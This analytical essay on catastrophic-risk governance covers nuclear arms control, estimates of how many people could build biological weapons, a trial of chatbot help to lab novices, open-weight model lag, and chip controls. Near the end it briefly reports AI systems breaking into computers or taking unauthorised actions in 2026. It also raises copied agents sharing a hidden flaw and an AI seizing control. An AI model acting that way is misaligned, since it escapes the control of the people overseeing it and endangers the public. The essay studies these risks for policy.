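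Arms control is meant to keep R close to L by limiting the weapons that could carry out a disarming strike, and to keep q low by giving each side better information about the other. The world's stockpile peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986 and is now about 12,000. *New START on the Brink* (Liang and Kimball, 2026) credits agreements between Washington and Moscow for the large cuts since the Cold War. The remaining warheads could still cause a catastrophe, so reducing the total is only part of the agreements' value.

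New START, the last of these treaties, limited the United States and Russia to 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers each. It expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two arsenals without legally binding limits for the first time in decades, according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026). Russia had offered to keep to the main limits for another year, without verification. Lewis (2026) says in *The 700 Club* that Washington never formally answered.

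On 19 November 2026 the presidents of the United States, Russia and China agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contains no steps towards limiting arsenals (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026). Lewis proposes that all three promise to stay below the old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. By his figures, some of them several years old, the United States has 659, Russia 540 and China about 492, so none of them would have to dismantle any. The countries could count most of these by satellite, without inspections on the ground. The promise would not limit warheads, which China could keep building, but it might delay an arms race long enough for talks.

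Some older arrangements still work. The United States and Russia run *nuclear risk reduction centres*, offices that can exchange urgent messages at any hour. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* reports that Washington used them on 11 September 2001 to assure Moscow that the US military alert was not aimed at Russia. China has no equivalent centre and barely any such agreements with the United States.

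### A smaller enrichment plant

Changes in technology may make the chokepoint narrower or wider. On 30 November 2026 the American nuclear regulator licensed the first commercial plant to enrich uranium with lasers, which Global Laser Enrichment plans to build in Kentucky (World Nuclear News, *NRC issues licence for world's first commercial laser enrichment plant*, 2026). The company says its method enriches uranium more at each stage, in a smaller plant that uses less power (Freedom Bunker, *NRC Clears GLE’s Paducah Laser Enrichment Plant Two Months Early*, 2026).

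These features appeal to commercial operators, but they would also make a secret plant harder to find, because inspectors and intelligence agencies look for large buildings and heavy power use. Nobody has yet confirmed the company's claim at commercial scale. The plant would cost $1.76 billion (WKMS, *Global Laser Enrichment granted license for first-of-its-kind uranium facility in Paducah*, 2026), so laser enrichment is not within an amateur's reach. The licence allows enrichment only up to 8 per cent, production should start by the end of 2030, and the company has not made a final decision to invest (Fakti.bg, *US approves first laser uranium enrichment plant*).

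Uranium enrichment has already become a weaker barrier once. Early enrichment plants were among the largest buildings in the world, and the centrifuge plants that replaced them were much smaller. Centrifuges helped Pakistan build a bomb and gave Khan technology to sell, but enrichment remained beyond the reach of any private group. Lasers may similarly enable a few more states to build a bomb before they enable any individual to do so. If enrichment plants became harder to find, governments could watch the uranium supply more closely, since even a very small plant would need uranium.

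### Technologies without a scarce material

Sandberg compares many attempts to restrict technologies and finds that bans tend to work when the necessary infrastructure is large, expensive and visible, when few people want the technology, or when one authority can make and enforce the decision. None of the bans he examined was completely effective, and they tended to fail when people had strong reasons to develop the technology and could do so cheaply in places that were hard to monitor.

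Nuclear weapons meet the first of these conditions unusually well, but encryption software did not meet it. In the 1990s the American government tried to stop advanced encryption from spreading abroad, but anyone could copy the code and send it over the internet. A government that wants to control such a technology has to look for another chokepoint, such as specialised equipment, a service that only a few companies provide or, for artificial intelligence, advanced computer chips.

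Most of the system that limits the spread of nuclear weapons would have no equivalent for a threat without a chokepoint. Inspectors would have no material to count, and exporters would have nothing distinctive to withhold. Alliances and second-strike forces would not help much either. They can persuade a government that it doesn't need a bomb or dare not use one, but they would not restrain an attacker whom nobody can identify, or the "apocalyptic residual", the few people who would cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves.

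## How many people could cause mass death, and how many would?

If a weapon needs no scarce material, skill is the main limit on the number of capable actors. Nobody keeps a register of people with dangerous skills, so researchers have estimated their number in biology from scientific publications and university degrees.

For *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, Sotos searched PubMed, a database of medical research, for articles on genetic techniques published from 2008 to 2015. He found about 585,000, with about 1.56 million author names. Almost 180,000 of those names appeared on five or more of the articles.

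These counts are much higher than the number of capable actors. Some people publish under more than one name, and an author may have contributed only statistics or patient records. Sotos accepts that far fewer people engineer organisms. He treats the authors as a pool of people whom new techniques could make capable, and thinks a few innovations could quickly raise the number of capable actors to 10,000.

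Kevin Esvelt, a biotechnologist at MIT, has published lower estimates. His testimony to a committee of the US Congress, *Pandemic virus prediction and the proliferation of accessible weapons of mass destruction* (Esvelt, 2021), began with the two million people who earned doctorates in the life sciences or similar fields over 30 years. He assumed that one in twenty had relevant laboratory training, and that one in twenty of those could produce a known virus by following published instructions. That leaves 5,000 people, and he thought there might be about as many capable technicians and students.

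A year later, Esvelt (2022) used a different method in *Delay, Detect, Defend*. American universities had awarded about 2,500 doctorates in virology in 20 years. He assumed that at least three times as many scientists in other fields had the necessary skills, for a total of at least 10,000, and that the United States trains about a third of the world's total.

| Group | Estimated number |
|---|---|
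| Authors of at least one article on genetic techniques | 1.56 million |
| Authors of five or more | 180,000 |
| Doctorates able to follow the simplest instructions (Esvelt, 2022) | 30,000 |
| Doctorates able to produce most known viruses (Esvelt, 2021) | 5,000 |

Esvelt's two figures differ by a factor of six, and both depend on fractions he assumed. If he had used one in ten instead of one in twenty at both steps of the first calculation, the answer would have been 20,000. Mother Jones' *The DNA of Deadly Pathogens Is Easy to Obtain* calls the figure of 30,000 a "back-of-the-napkin" estimate. A better estimate would require testing a sample of scientists to see how many could do the work.

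The people Esvelt counts may not be able to cause a pandemic. He testified in 2021 that, as far as anyone knew, nobody had a credible pandemic weapon, because scientists had not identified a new virus that would clearly cause a pandemic. If a laboratory identified such a virus and published the finding, the number of capable actors could rise from zero to thousands almost at once, far faster than nuclear weapons ever spread.

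### Skills that are hard to write down

Some skills can only be learned by practice. A novice baker can learn from a recipe how long to knead dough, but not how it should feel when it is ready. Sociologists call such skill *tacit knowledge*, and laboratory work depends on it too. If tacit knowledge is important enough, far fewer people can carry out published instructions than can read them.

*Delay, Detect, Defend* argues that this barrier is weakening, because scientists write detailed protocols so that others can succeed without it. According to Esvelt, other laboratories typically reproduce an advance in biotechnology within a year, undergraduates can do so after about five years, and secondary school students can after 12 or 13.

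But these students usually have a teacher and a working laboratory, and someone working in secret can't easily ask a colleague why an experiment failed. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* lists as a "myth" the idea that the growth of amateur biology could give terrorists the knowledge and tools they need. A US National Academies study takes a position between these views. According to the summary in *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023), the study found real bottlenecks to making and modifying pathogens, but most or all of them could be overcome in time.

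### What Aum Shinrikyo achieved

The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo is the best test of what a rich and determined group can do. Seiichi Endo, a virologist from Kyoto University who joined the sect in 1987, started its biological programme in 1990 and led it until his arrest in 1995. *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2023) reports that the sect allegedly spent more than $10 million a year developing weapons.

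*Aum Shinrikyo's efforts to produce biological weapons* examines every alleged effort and concludes that each one either failed or never took place. The group did produce sarin, a chemical nerve agent, and in March 1995 members released it on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands.

Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, investigated the sect's difficulties, partly by interviewing leading members, some of them on death row (NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*). Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, thought tacit knowledge helped to explain the difference between the sect's biological and chemical programmes. He said that growing bacteria requires a "hands-on feel", whereas a person with suitable training can make a chemical weapon by following a recipe (CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011)). Endo had trained with viruses, so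 his degree did not give him all the skills he needed to work with bacteria.

Esvelt, however, told Mother Jones that he found it hard to imagine a virologist with Endo's training being unable to assemble an influenza virus today. Both may be right, because Danzig was explaining a failure with the bacteria and methods of the 1990s, while Esvelt meant viruses and today's methods. One failed programme is good evidence that money and a doctorate were not enough in 1995, but weaker evidence about what they could achieve now.

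### Who would press the button?

In *Agential Risks*, Torres (2016) asks who would deliberately destroy humanity if everyone had a "doomsday button" within reach. Anyone who wanted to press it would have to accept their own death and want everyone else to die. This excludes nearly all governments and political terrorists, who want to change the world and need people to be alive afterwards. Torres found sects that had committed mass suicide and others that wanted to destroy most of the world, but no notable group that wanted both.

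Some individuals come closer. Eric Harris, one of the two students who murdered 13 people at Columbine High School in 1999, wrote in his diary that he wanted to kill mankind. Torres thinks both would plausibly have pressed the button. This is a guess, and pressing a button takes only a moment. Making a weapon could take years, during which a person might change their mind.

Aims other than extinction also matter for policy. In *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, Torres (2023) distinguishes extinction from killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilisation and starting an apocalyptic war. Any of these could meet Bostrom's definition of devastation.

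Aum Shinrikyo's leader hoped to provoke an apocalyptic war. But the sociologist Mark Juergensmeyer, who interviewed members after the sect's 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, concluded that they did not want to annihilate humanity and expected to survive the apocalypse and rebuild the world. *Who shapes global risk?* (FJehn, 2026) cites this as a reason not to treat the sect as proof that groups want human extinction. The sect's members could still belong on a list of dangerous actors, because a group that expects to survive a catastrophe may be more willing to cause one.

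Kallenborn and Ackerman think that among eight billion people at least a handful almost certainly want to destroy humanity. Groups are a different matter. Most ways of causing such a catastrophe are currently much easier for several people than for one, and those people would have to share the motive. Kallenborn and Ackerman find three plausible ideologies:

- the belief that the world must be destroyed so that a better one can replace it
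- extreme environmentalism, which regards humanity as a disease of the planet
- strong negative utilitarianism, the view that reducing suffering is all that matters, from which some infer that it would be kind to end all life

They knew of no violent group that had explicitly adopted the third of these. But in 2025, a man inspired by a similar ideology, that people should not be born, bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs. He used conventional explosives and killed only himself.

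### Accidents need no motive

Torres also distinguishes "terror" from "error", and argues that far more people might cause a catastrophe by accident than on purpose. Laboratory records give this some support. Gopal and colleagues report that American laboratories registered to handle the most dangerous pathogens each have a 0.25 per cent chance per year of accidentally infecting someone. For high-security laboratories funded by the National Institutes of Health, the figure is 1.6 per cent. A hundred laboratories would have about one infection every four years at the lower rate, and more than one a year at the higher rate.

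Most of these infections would not spread, and few laboratories work with anything that could cause a severe pandemic. But such accidents happen regularly even where staff are trained and laboratories are inspected, while deliberate attacks by scientists are extremely rare. Counting only the people who want to kill would therefore miss much of the risk.

### What surveys can tell us about intent

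Political psychologists have tried to measure destructive wishes in the general population. Michael Bang Petersen and his colleagues use the term "need for chaos" for a desire to tear down the existing order. They ask people whether they agree, for example, that society should be burned to the ground. Many people agree with statements like this, but agreeing on a survey doesn't commit them to doing anything. Some are expressing anger at politicians, and others are joking or not paying attention.

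Such errors make it almost impossible to measure a very rare intention. If one person in a million really wanted to destroy civilisation, a survey of 5,000 people would have a 0.5 per cent chance of including one. If 1 per cent of respondents answered carelessly and half of those happened to say they wanted to destroy civilisation, the survey would count 25 would-be destroyers. Surveys may show whether anger is becoming more common, but they can't measure the apocalyptic residual.

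Strong beliefs are also poor evidence of violent intent. In a 2010 poll that Torres cites, 41 per cent of Americans said that Jesus would definitely or probably return by 2050. Hardly any of them have tried to hasten the end of the world.

### Counting people with both the skill and the intent

Gopal and colleagues avoid surveys by counting actual mass murderers who had the relevant laboratory skills or could easily have learned them. They find one clear case in 50 years, Endo, and three possible ones: two members of al-Qaeda with training in the life sciences, and a neuroscience student who attacked a Colorado cinema in 2012. They leave out Bruce Ivins, the US Army microbiologist whom investigators blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters, because nothing suggests he wanted to kill indiscriminately.

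If between 5,000 and 30,000 people had been capable throughout those 50 years, one to four cases would mean a yearly rate of between one in 1.5 million and one in 62,500 capable people. The true rate was probably higher, because fewer people had the skills in the 1970s. The evidence is also very limited. Even if we should have expected three clear cases in that period, there would have been a one in five chance of seeing no more than one.

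Gopal and colleagues then allow for people who would learn the skills if they knew they could start a pandemic. They assume that one to three others would acquire the training for each malicious person who already has it. This gives 2 to 16 people in 50 years, or one attempt every 3 to 25 years. The estimate is for a world where instructions for making a pandemic virus are public.

Over a century, that would mean 4 to 32 attempts. If every attempt would succeed unless stopped, the authorities would have to stop between 97 and 99.7 per cent of them to have a 90 per cent chance that none succeeds. The calculation is crude, and the assumption about retraining is little more than a guess. But it shows that a government might need a very high interception rate even if only a handful of people in each generation have the ability and the will.

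### Are capable people less likely to be willing?

Multiplying the number of capable actors by the share of the whole population that is willing correctly estimates how many people would cause mass death only if ability and will are independent. There are good reasons to think they aren't. Becoming a skilled biologist takes years of patience and cooperation, which may be rare in people consumed by hatred. The Columbine killers planned to kill far more people than they did, and all 488 people in the school cafeteria could have died if their largest bombs had exploded. Kallenborn and Ackerman likewise observe that groups seeking to destroy humanity have always had far more ambition than capability.

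But a determined person may learn a skill in order to do harm with it. Sotos considers someone who learns a technology specifically to end civilisation. Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", had been a mathematics professor at Berkeley and wrote about "the immense power of biotechnology". He never trained as a biologist, but he probably could have. A group can also recruit people who already have the skills, as Aum Shinrikyo did with Endo.

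Suppose that one person in a million is willing to cause mass death and that 30,000 people are able to. If the two traits are independent, we should expect 0.03 people to have both, so there would probably be none. But one in a million of the world's population is about 8,000 people. If one in a thousand of them learned the skill on purpose, eight people would have both traits, more than 250 times as many as we would expect if the traits were independent.

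The number of existing experts may therefore matter less than how hard it is to become one. As long as training takes many years, most people willing to cause mass death will never start or never finish. If it took a few weeks, many more of them might succeed, and the fact that today's biologists are unusually peaceful would offer little protection.

### Is destruction really getting easier?

Hanson had yet to see a data series showing that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, bombs, poison, germs, aeroplanes or computer hacking. This was his main complaint about people's frequent warnings of such a trend. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could not kill more people than someone could 200 or 2,000 years ago.

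Kelly's claim is more plausible than it sounds. In 2015 a co-pilot deliberately crashed a Germanwings airliner and killed the 149 other people on board, but an arsonist in a crowded theatre could have killed as many two centuries earlier. Hanson also quoted Sandberg, who compared an index of weapons' lethality with their cost. The most powerful weapons had become far more lethal, but an assault rifle was about as deadly per dollar as a nuclear bomb. Heavier weapons also needed large support teams, and Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage done by small actors.

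Experience in biology is reassuring too. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* describes discussions with scientists from more than 30 Swiss institutes. Only one participant had been involved in a case of suspected deliberate misuse. Most thought the risk of misuse was very low compared with other criminal or terrorist threats. They pointed out that the anthrax letters were the only large-scale misuse of research so far, although many of the tools had existed for years.

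This record would be strong evidence if many people had been able to cause a pandemic and none had done so. But if Esvelt is right that nobody has yet had a credible pandemic weapon, we can learn almost nothing from it about how many people would use one. Even if a small group had been capable and none of them had attacked, that would be weak evidence. If 1,000 people had been capable for 30 years and none had attacked, we could be 95 per cent confident only that each person's chance of attacking was below about one in 10,000 per year. Among a million capable people, a rate just below that would produce almost 100 attacks a year.

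Hanson's demand for data is still reasonable. If a lack of past disasters never counted as evidence, people could defend even far-fetched fears the same way. But casualty figures are a poor way to settle the matter, because they would reveal a new capability only after someone had used it. It would be better to test directly whether people with little training can now do things that used to require experts. If they can't, the sceptics have a much stronger case.

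FJehn objects that so much attention to lone killers is misplaced, because governments, armies and large companies have resources that individuals lack and create most of today's catastrophic risk. This agrees with Sandberg and Nelson's finding that powerful actors are the more likely source of an attack that takes many difficult steps. The argument is a good reason not to neglect institutions now, but it becomes weaker as the steps get easier.

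### Could fewer people want to do it?

Bostrom expects little direct benefit from halving the apocalyptic residual. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, is more hopeful. He points out that membership in this group is not fixed, so researchers should ask which experiences bring someone into it, and his own answer is totalitarianism. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, an astrophysicist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth.

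Ćirković recommends resisting totalitarian movements and deradicalising people who might become dangerous. He thinks this could gain time even if some dangerous people remained. He also warns that mass surveillance could create the kind of society that radicalises people. If a surveillance system stopped 90 per cent of would-be attackers but multiplied their number by ten, as many would succeed as before.

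A character in a novel is not evidence that this happens often, and the known cases fit the theory poorly. Harris and Kaczynski grew up in the United States, and Aum Shinrikyo arose in democratic Japan, although the sect controlled its members harshly. Ćirković's warning about surveillance is more persuasive than his explanation of who becomes an attacker, because the warning requires only that some people react badly to being watched.

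Another proposal is to keep people with dangerous personalities away from power. In a 2020 report, which FJehn summarises, David Althaus and Tobias Baumann recommend research into how to detect people who score high in Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. They are mainly concerned about future dictators, since tyrants such as Hitler and Stalin could do so much harm only because they controlled a state. Similar screening could apply to people who work with dangerous technologies.

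Screening is difficult because very few of the people screened would be dangerous. Suppose that three out of 30,000 scientists would misuse their skills. A test that identified all three but wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the others would flag 303 people, 300 of them harmless. An employer might accept that error rate when deciding who may handle the most dangerous material, but it would be far too high to justify arresting anyone.

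A personality test could also miss people with unusual motives. Someone who wants to end all life out of pity for its suffering might score low on sadism, and a careless scientist might have no malevolent traits. Screening would also fail to reach people who learn the skill outside any institution that could test them.

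## How does artificial intelligence change the number of capable actors?

Someone who wants to learn a dangerous skill outside any institution can now ask a chatbot for help. If the help is good enough, artificial intelligence (AI) will increase the number of people who can make weapons. AI models can also be dangerous themselves, for example as tools for breaking into computer systems, and more people are getting access to them. An AI system that acts without instructions might itself count as a capable actor.

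### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The largest test of whether chatbots help novices do laboratory biology took place in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Participants spent eight weeks on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but no instructions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the chatbots' filters for dangerous requests switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

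Four of the people with chatbots (5.2 per cent) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of those without (6.6 per cent). The chatbots seemed to help with parts of the work. Of the people who had them, 69 per cent grew cells successfully, against 55 per cent of the others, and they typically did so about six days sooner. They also got further in 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Combining the results from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a chatbot made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling.

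The trial was too small to show whether chatbots helped, because so few people in either group succeeded. Experts surveyed beforehand had expected success rates of 27 per cent with chatbots and 12 per cent without. At the rates that occurred, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is fairly good evidence that the chatbots of mid-2025 did not give novices a virologist's skills, but it does little to rule out a smaller benefit.

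Increasing the number of attempts by a factor of 1.4 would not change the work of the police very much. If ten attempts at mass murder would otherwise succeed in a century, the police have to stop 99.0 per cent of them for a 90 per cent chance that none does. With fourteen attempts, they have to stop 99.3 per cent.

Five participants succeeded with only the internet, which shows that a few novices can learn a good deal of laboratory biology in two months without AI. But the researchers supplied the building, equipment and materials, and simplified some of the tasks, so we can't conclude that any of the participants could have made a dangerous virus alone.

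### Did the novices lack skill or good advice?

One explanation for the result is that the novices lacked tacit knowledge. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, perhaps because a video can show how a technique should look.

Another explanation is that the chatbots gave bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined a task in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA, which takes no manual skill, and then join them together. By the original count, 56 people in the chatbot group had asked for the right pieces, but many of them had also asked for wrong ones. The participants' notebooks showed that only 29 people had used both the right pieces and the right method in their final attempt. Twelve people finished the task, so the success rate at the laboratory bench could have been as high as 12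 out of 29, or 41 per cent, instead of the 21 per cent implied by the original count.

Sixty people in the chatbot group had asked for materials. If all of them had received correct advice and 41 per cent had then succeeded, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who noticed bad advice may also have been more careful at the bench. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants, and that they handle badly written questions better. A new trial might therefore find a larger effect.

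Other tests suggest that getting advice is now the smaller obstacle. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute finds that models outperform experts with doctorates at writing laboratory protocols and working out why experiments failed. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate at computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet.

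If AI supplies the advice, the remaining protection is the difficulty of the physical work. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that governments shouldn't rely on this difficulty, because the simplest ways to misuse biology require only basic laboratory skills. The 2025 trial gives their argument some support, because more than half of the people without chatbots managed to grow cells, a task thought to be hard to learn without a teacher. But very few people finished the later tasks, which supports the opposite view.

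### People who already have some training

People with some university training in biology may be a greater concern than novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that they could gain more from AI because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers better. Filippa Lentzos, a security researcher at King's College London, likewise says that AI amplifies existing expertise, according to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase* ("Artificial intelligence used in experiments with dangerous viruses").

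AI could greatly increase the number of capable actors by helping people who are already trained. Esvelt estimated in 2021 that only 5,000 of about 100,000 trained people with doctorates could produce a known virus from published instructions. If AI enabled the other 95,000 to do it, the number of capable actors with doctorates would rise twentyfold, even if no novice ever succeeded.

Digi24 reports that in September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which trained researchers had tried to use its chatbot, Claude, for potentially dangerous work with viruses or toxins. In one case, the researchers were planning experiments that could adapt a bird flu virus to spread more easily among mammals. Legitimate laboratories do similar experiments to prepare for pandemics, so the researchers may not have intended harm. A company can notice such requests when the model runs on its own computers,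 as Anthropic did in these cases.

### Thresholds and small steps

Several AI developers have promised to add safeguards once a model crosses a *capability threshold*, such as giving novices substantial help with a biological weapon. They need tests to determine when a model has crossed it, but good tests are slow and expensive. The 2025 trial took eight weeks in a laboratory, and developers often release a new model within a few months of the last one.

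The company Reflection used a much cheaper test before it released its Beam model. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus with help from either Beam or Kimi K3, an already available Chinese model. Nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. The sample was small and included an outlier, and the results were not statistically significant. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help. That may be true, but the trial was too small to establish it. The company has begun laboratory trials for its more capable models.

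Reflection compared Beam with Kimi K3 to measure the *marginal risk* of its release, meaning the danger it would add to what people could already do. This is reasonable for one decision, since withholding Beam would achieve little if people could already download an equally helpful model. But if every developer compares its model with the previous one, a series of acceptable increases in risk can add up to an unacceptable one. If each model gives an attacker 10 per cent more help than the last, the tenth successor gives about 2.6 times as much as the original. Comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as people working without AI, would show the total increase.

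### How soon do open models catch up?

A model's *weights* are the numbers it learns during training, which determine how it behaves. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and lets people use the model over the internet, so it can block requests and ban customers. Anybody can download an *open-weight* model, run it on their own or rented computers, and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copies.

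Only a few companies can build the most capable closed models, but open-weight models soon reach the same level. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of the research organisation Epoch AI measured the average lag in May 2026, and Raschka (2026) made a similar comparison in December in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Barry's later *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* cover the skills needed for cyberattacks.

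| Comparison | Lag behind closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| General ability, best open model in December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| General ability, best American open model in December 2026 | 177 days | Raschka |
| Short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 | 4 months | AISI |
| Long simulated cyberattacks, GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months | AISI |
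| Cyber skills, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

AISI measured a lag of six to ten months on cyber tasks through most of 2025, and the gap has since narrowed. General ability shows no such clear trend, since Epoch AI had earlier estimated a lag of three months.

These figures depend on the tests used. The forum essay *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. By that estimate, a measured lag of four months would actually be nearly eight. AISI also warns that its figures don't show whether open models will match the unusually large jumps in cyber ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

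Open models are cheap, and they can be dangerous without being the best in the world if they are good enough for a particular attack. AISI estimates that a long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with one of Anthropic's models and $46 with GLM-5.2, which got about as far. British and American government testers found that Kimi K3 was well behind the leading American models at cyberattacks, but that its safeguards did nothing to stop it from helping with them, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

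### How much time does the lag give?

AISI describes the lag as preparation time. Before a dangerous ability becomes available without safeguards, people who defend computer systems can use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses. We can write the time they have as

time to prepare = head start + lag − delay

where the head start is the time between a developer discovering the ability in an unreleased model and releasing that model, the lag is the further time before an open model matches it, and the delay is how long governments and others take to find out and agree on what to do.

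Suppose the head start is two months, the lag is six and the delay is two. That leaves six months to prepare. If the defence takes 18 months to build, anyone with the open model will be able to attack for a year before the defence is ready. Acting as soon as the developer made its discovery would shorten that year by only two months. To close the gap, governments would have to triple the lag or start building the defence a year earlier, before they knew the ability existed. If somebody steals the closed model's weights, the lag might disappear.

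In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the American government before the announcement and kept their methods secret. Newer forms of encryption do not have these weaknesses. Both companies had expected to take several more years to switch their own systems to the newer forms, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027.

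The public reportedly faces no immediate threat. But if an open-weight model could find the same weaknesses six months after the announcement, two rich and well-informed companies would only just have finished switching encryption in time. Hospitals, small businesses and local governments would probably take longer, and a spy who had already copied their encrypted messages could still read them after the switch.

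### Chips are a weaker chokepoint than uranium

Training the most capable models requires tens of thousands of advanced chips. Nvidia designs most of these chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, and a single Dutch company, ASML, sells the machines that print their finest details. The data centres that hold them use as much electricity as a town, so they are hard to hide. Chips are therefore the input to AI most like fissile material, and the United States has restricted their export to China since 2022.

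The restrictions seem to have some effect. The American government recently tightened its rules for data centres elsewhere in Asia that rent chips to Chinese companies, and the developer of the GLM models has reportedly postponed releases because it lacks computing power. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that such limits could leave Chinese models about nine months behind, up from three to six. Part of the increase would come from American companies making it harder to copy their models through *distillation*, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one. An extra three to six months would help defenders, but the limits would only delay Chinese developers.

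Training a model to a given level of ability also takes less computation than it used to. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 calculations to train, and that DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model from December 2025, took a fifth as many. Yet DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 146 on Epoch's index of ability, while GPT-4 scores 126.

Suppose the cost of training a model to a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $37 million in three years and $1.4 million in six. If a government monitored only training runs that cost more than $100 million, it would miss a run that produced an equally capable model just over two years from now. Nuclear inspectors don't have this problem, because the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not fall this way.

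Finally, weights are information, so a thief can copy them without anything going missing from the owner's inventory. The Greek news site Newsit's *Κοινή ανακοίνωση OpenAI και Anthropic* (2026) ("Joint statement by OpenAI and Anthropic") relays a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's security can withstand ordinary attacks but not espionage by foreign states. A thief would still need chips to run a stolen model, but far fewer than the company needed to train it.

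### When the AI is the actor

Sotos's model allows for capable actors that are not human. This possibility is no longer only theoretical, because several AI systems broke into computers or took other unauthorised actions during 2026. It is still theoretical in biology, where Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project or tried to make a pathogen without instructions.

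AI systems are hard to count as actors because one model can run as thousands of copies. Suppose a thousand AI agents each have a one in 1,000 chance per year of doing something destructive. If they behave independently, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will, but practically no chance that a hundred will. If they are copies of one model and share a hidden flaw, there may be only a one in 1,000 chance that any of them acts destructively, but if one does, all thousand will.

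Copying AI agents therefore makes the biggest difference to catastrophes that need many actors. In Bostrom's easy-nukes story, destroying hundreds of cities takes hundreds of people, each with a reason to do it. With AI agents, one flaw or malicious instruction might lead hundreds of copies to act simultaneously, if they had the means.

AI could also reduce the number of people needed for a single attack. Bostrom's "moderately easy bio-doom" scenario takes five people working for a year, and any of them might talk to the police. If AI could do the work of four of them, the fifth could act alone, with no accomplices who might report the plan. The developer of a closed model could partly make up for the loss of informants by looking for suspicious requests, but could not do this for an open model running on a private computer.

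### Misuse, racing and slow damage

Misuse of AI by individuals is a single-actor threat, which taxes and lawsuits do little to prevent. A race between a few developers to build the most powerful AI is closer to a powerful-actor threat. Competition gives the people involved a reason to take risks even if they aren't malicious.

Suppose two companies are racing to build a system worth $100 billion to whichever finishes first. If both spend six months on safety tests, or if neither does, each has an even chance of winning. If only one skips the tests, it has a 90% chance. Skipping the tests therefore raises a company's expected winnings by $40 billion, whatever its rival does.

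Suppose that skipping the tests also adds a 1 per cent chance of an accident that does $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, as much as the whole prize. But a company with only $500 billion in assets can't pay for all the damage, so full liability adds just $5 billion to its expected costs, and it skips the tests. A fine of more than $40 billion would deter it. A rule that made both companies do the tests would cost them much less, since each would still have an even chance of winning. But a government can impose such a rule only on companies within its reach.

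AI can also do harm through many ordinary uses. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls this *accumulative* risk and contrasts it with *decisive* risk, in which a very powerful AI causes a sudden catastrophe, such as seizing control from humanity. In the accumulative case, manipulation, surveillance, insecure software and economic disruption gradually weaken society. None of them is a catastrophe alone, but they make one another worse, until society collapses after a shock it would otherwise have survived.

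It is hard to say how likely this is, because societies have adapted to other disruptive technologies and nobody knows how much disruption would be too much. But the argument doesn't depend on a superintelligent machine or a murderer, so a government that prevented every decisive catastrophe might still not be safe.

Taxes and liability are most promising against this kind of harm because the companies involved want to make money, no single act is disastrous, and the authorities can correct mistakes later. A court could make a company pay when its chatbot defrauds customers, and a small charge on automated messages would make sending billions of them unprofitable. Governments could collect the charge from a few AI and cloud companies, as they can collect a carbon tax from refineries.

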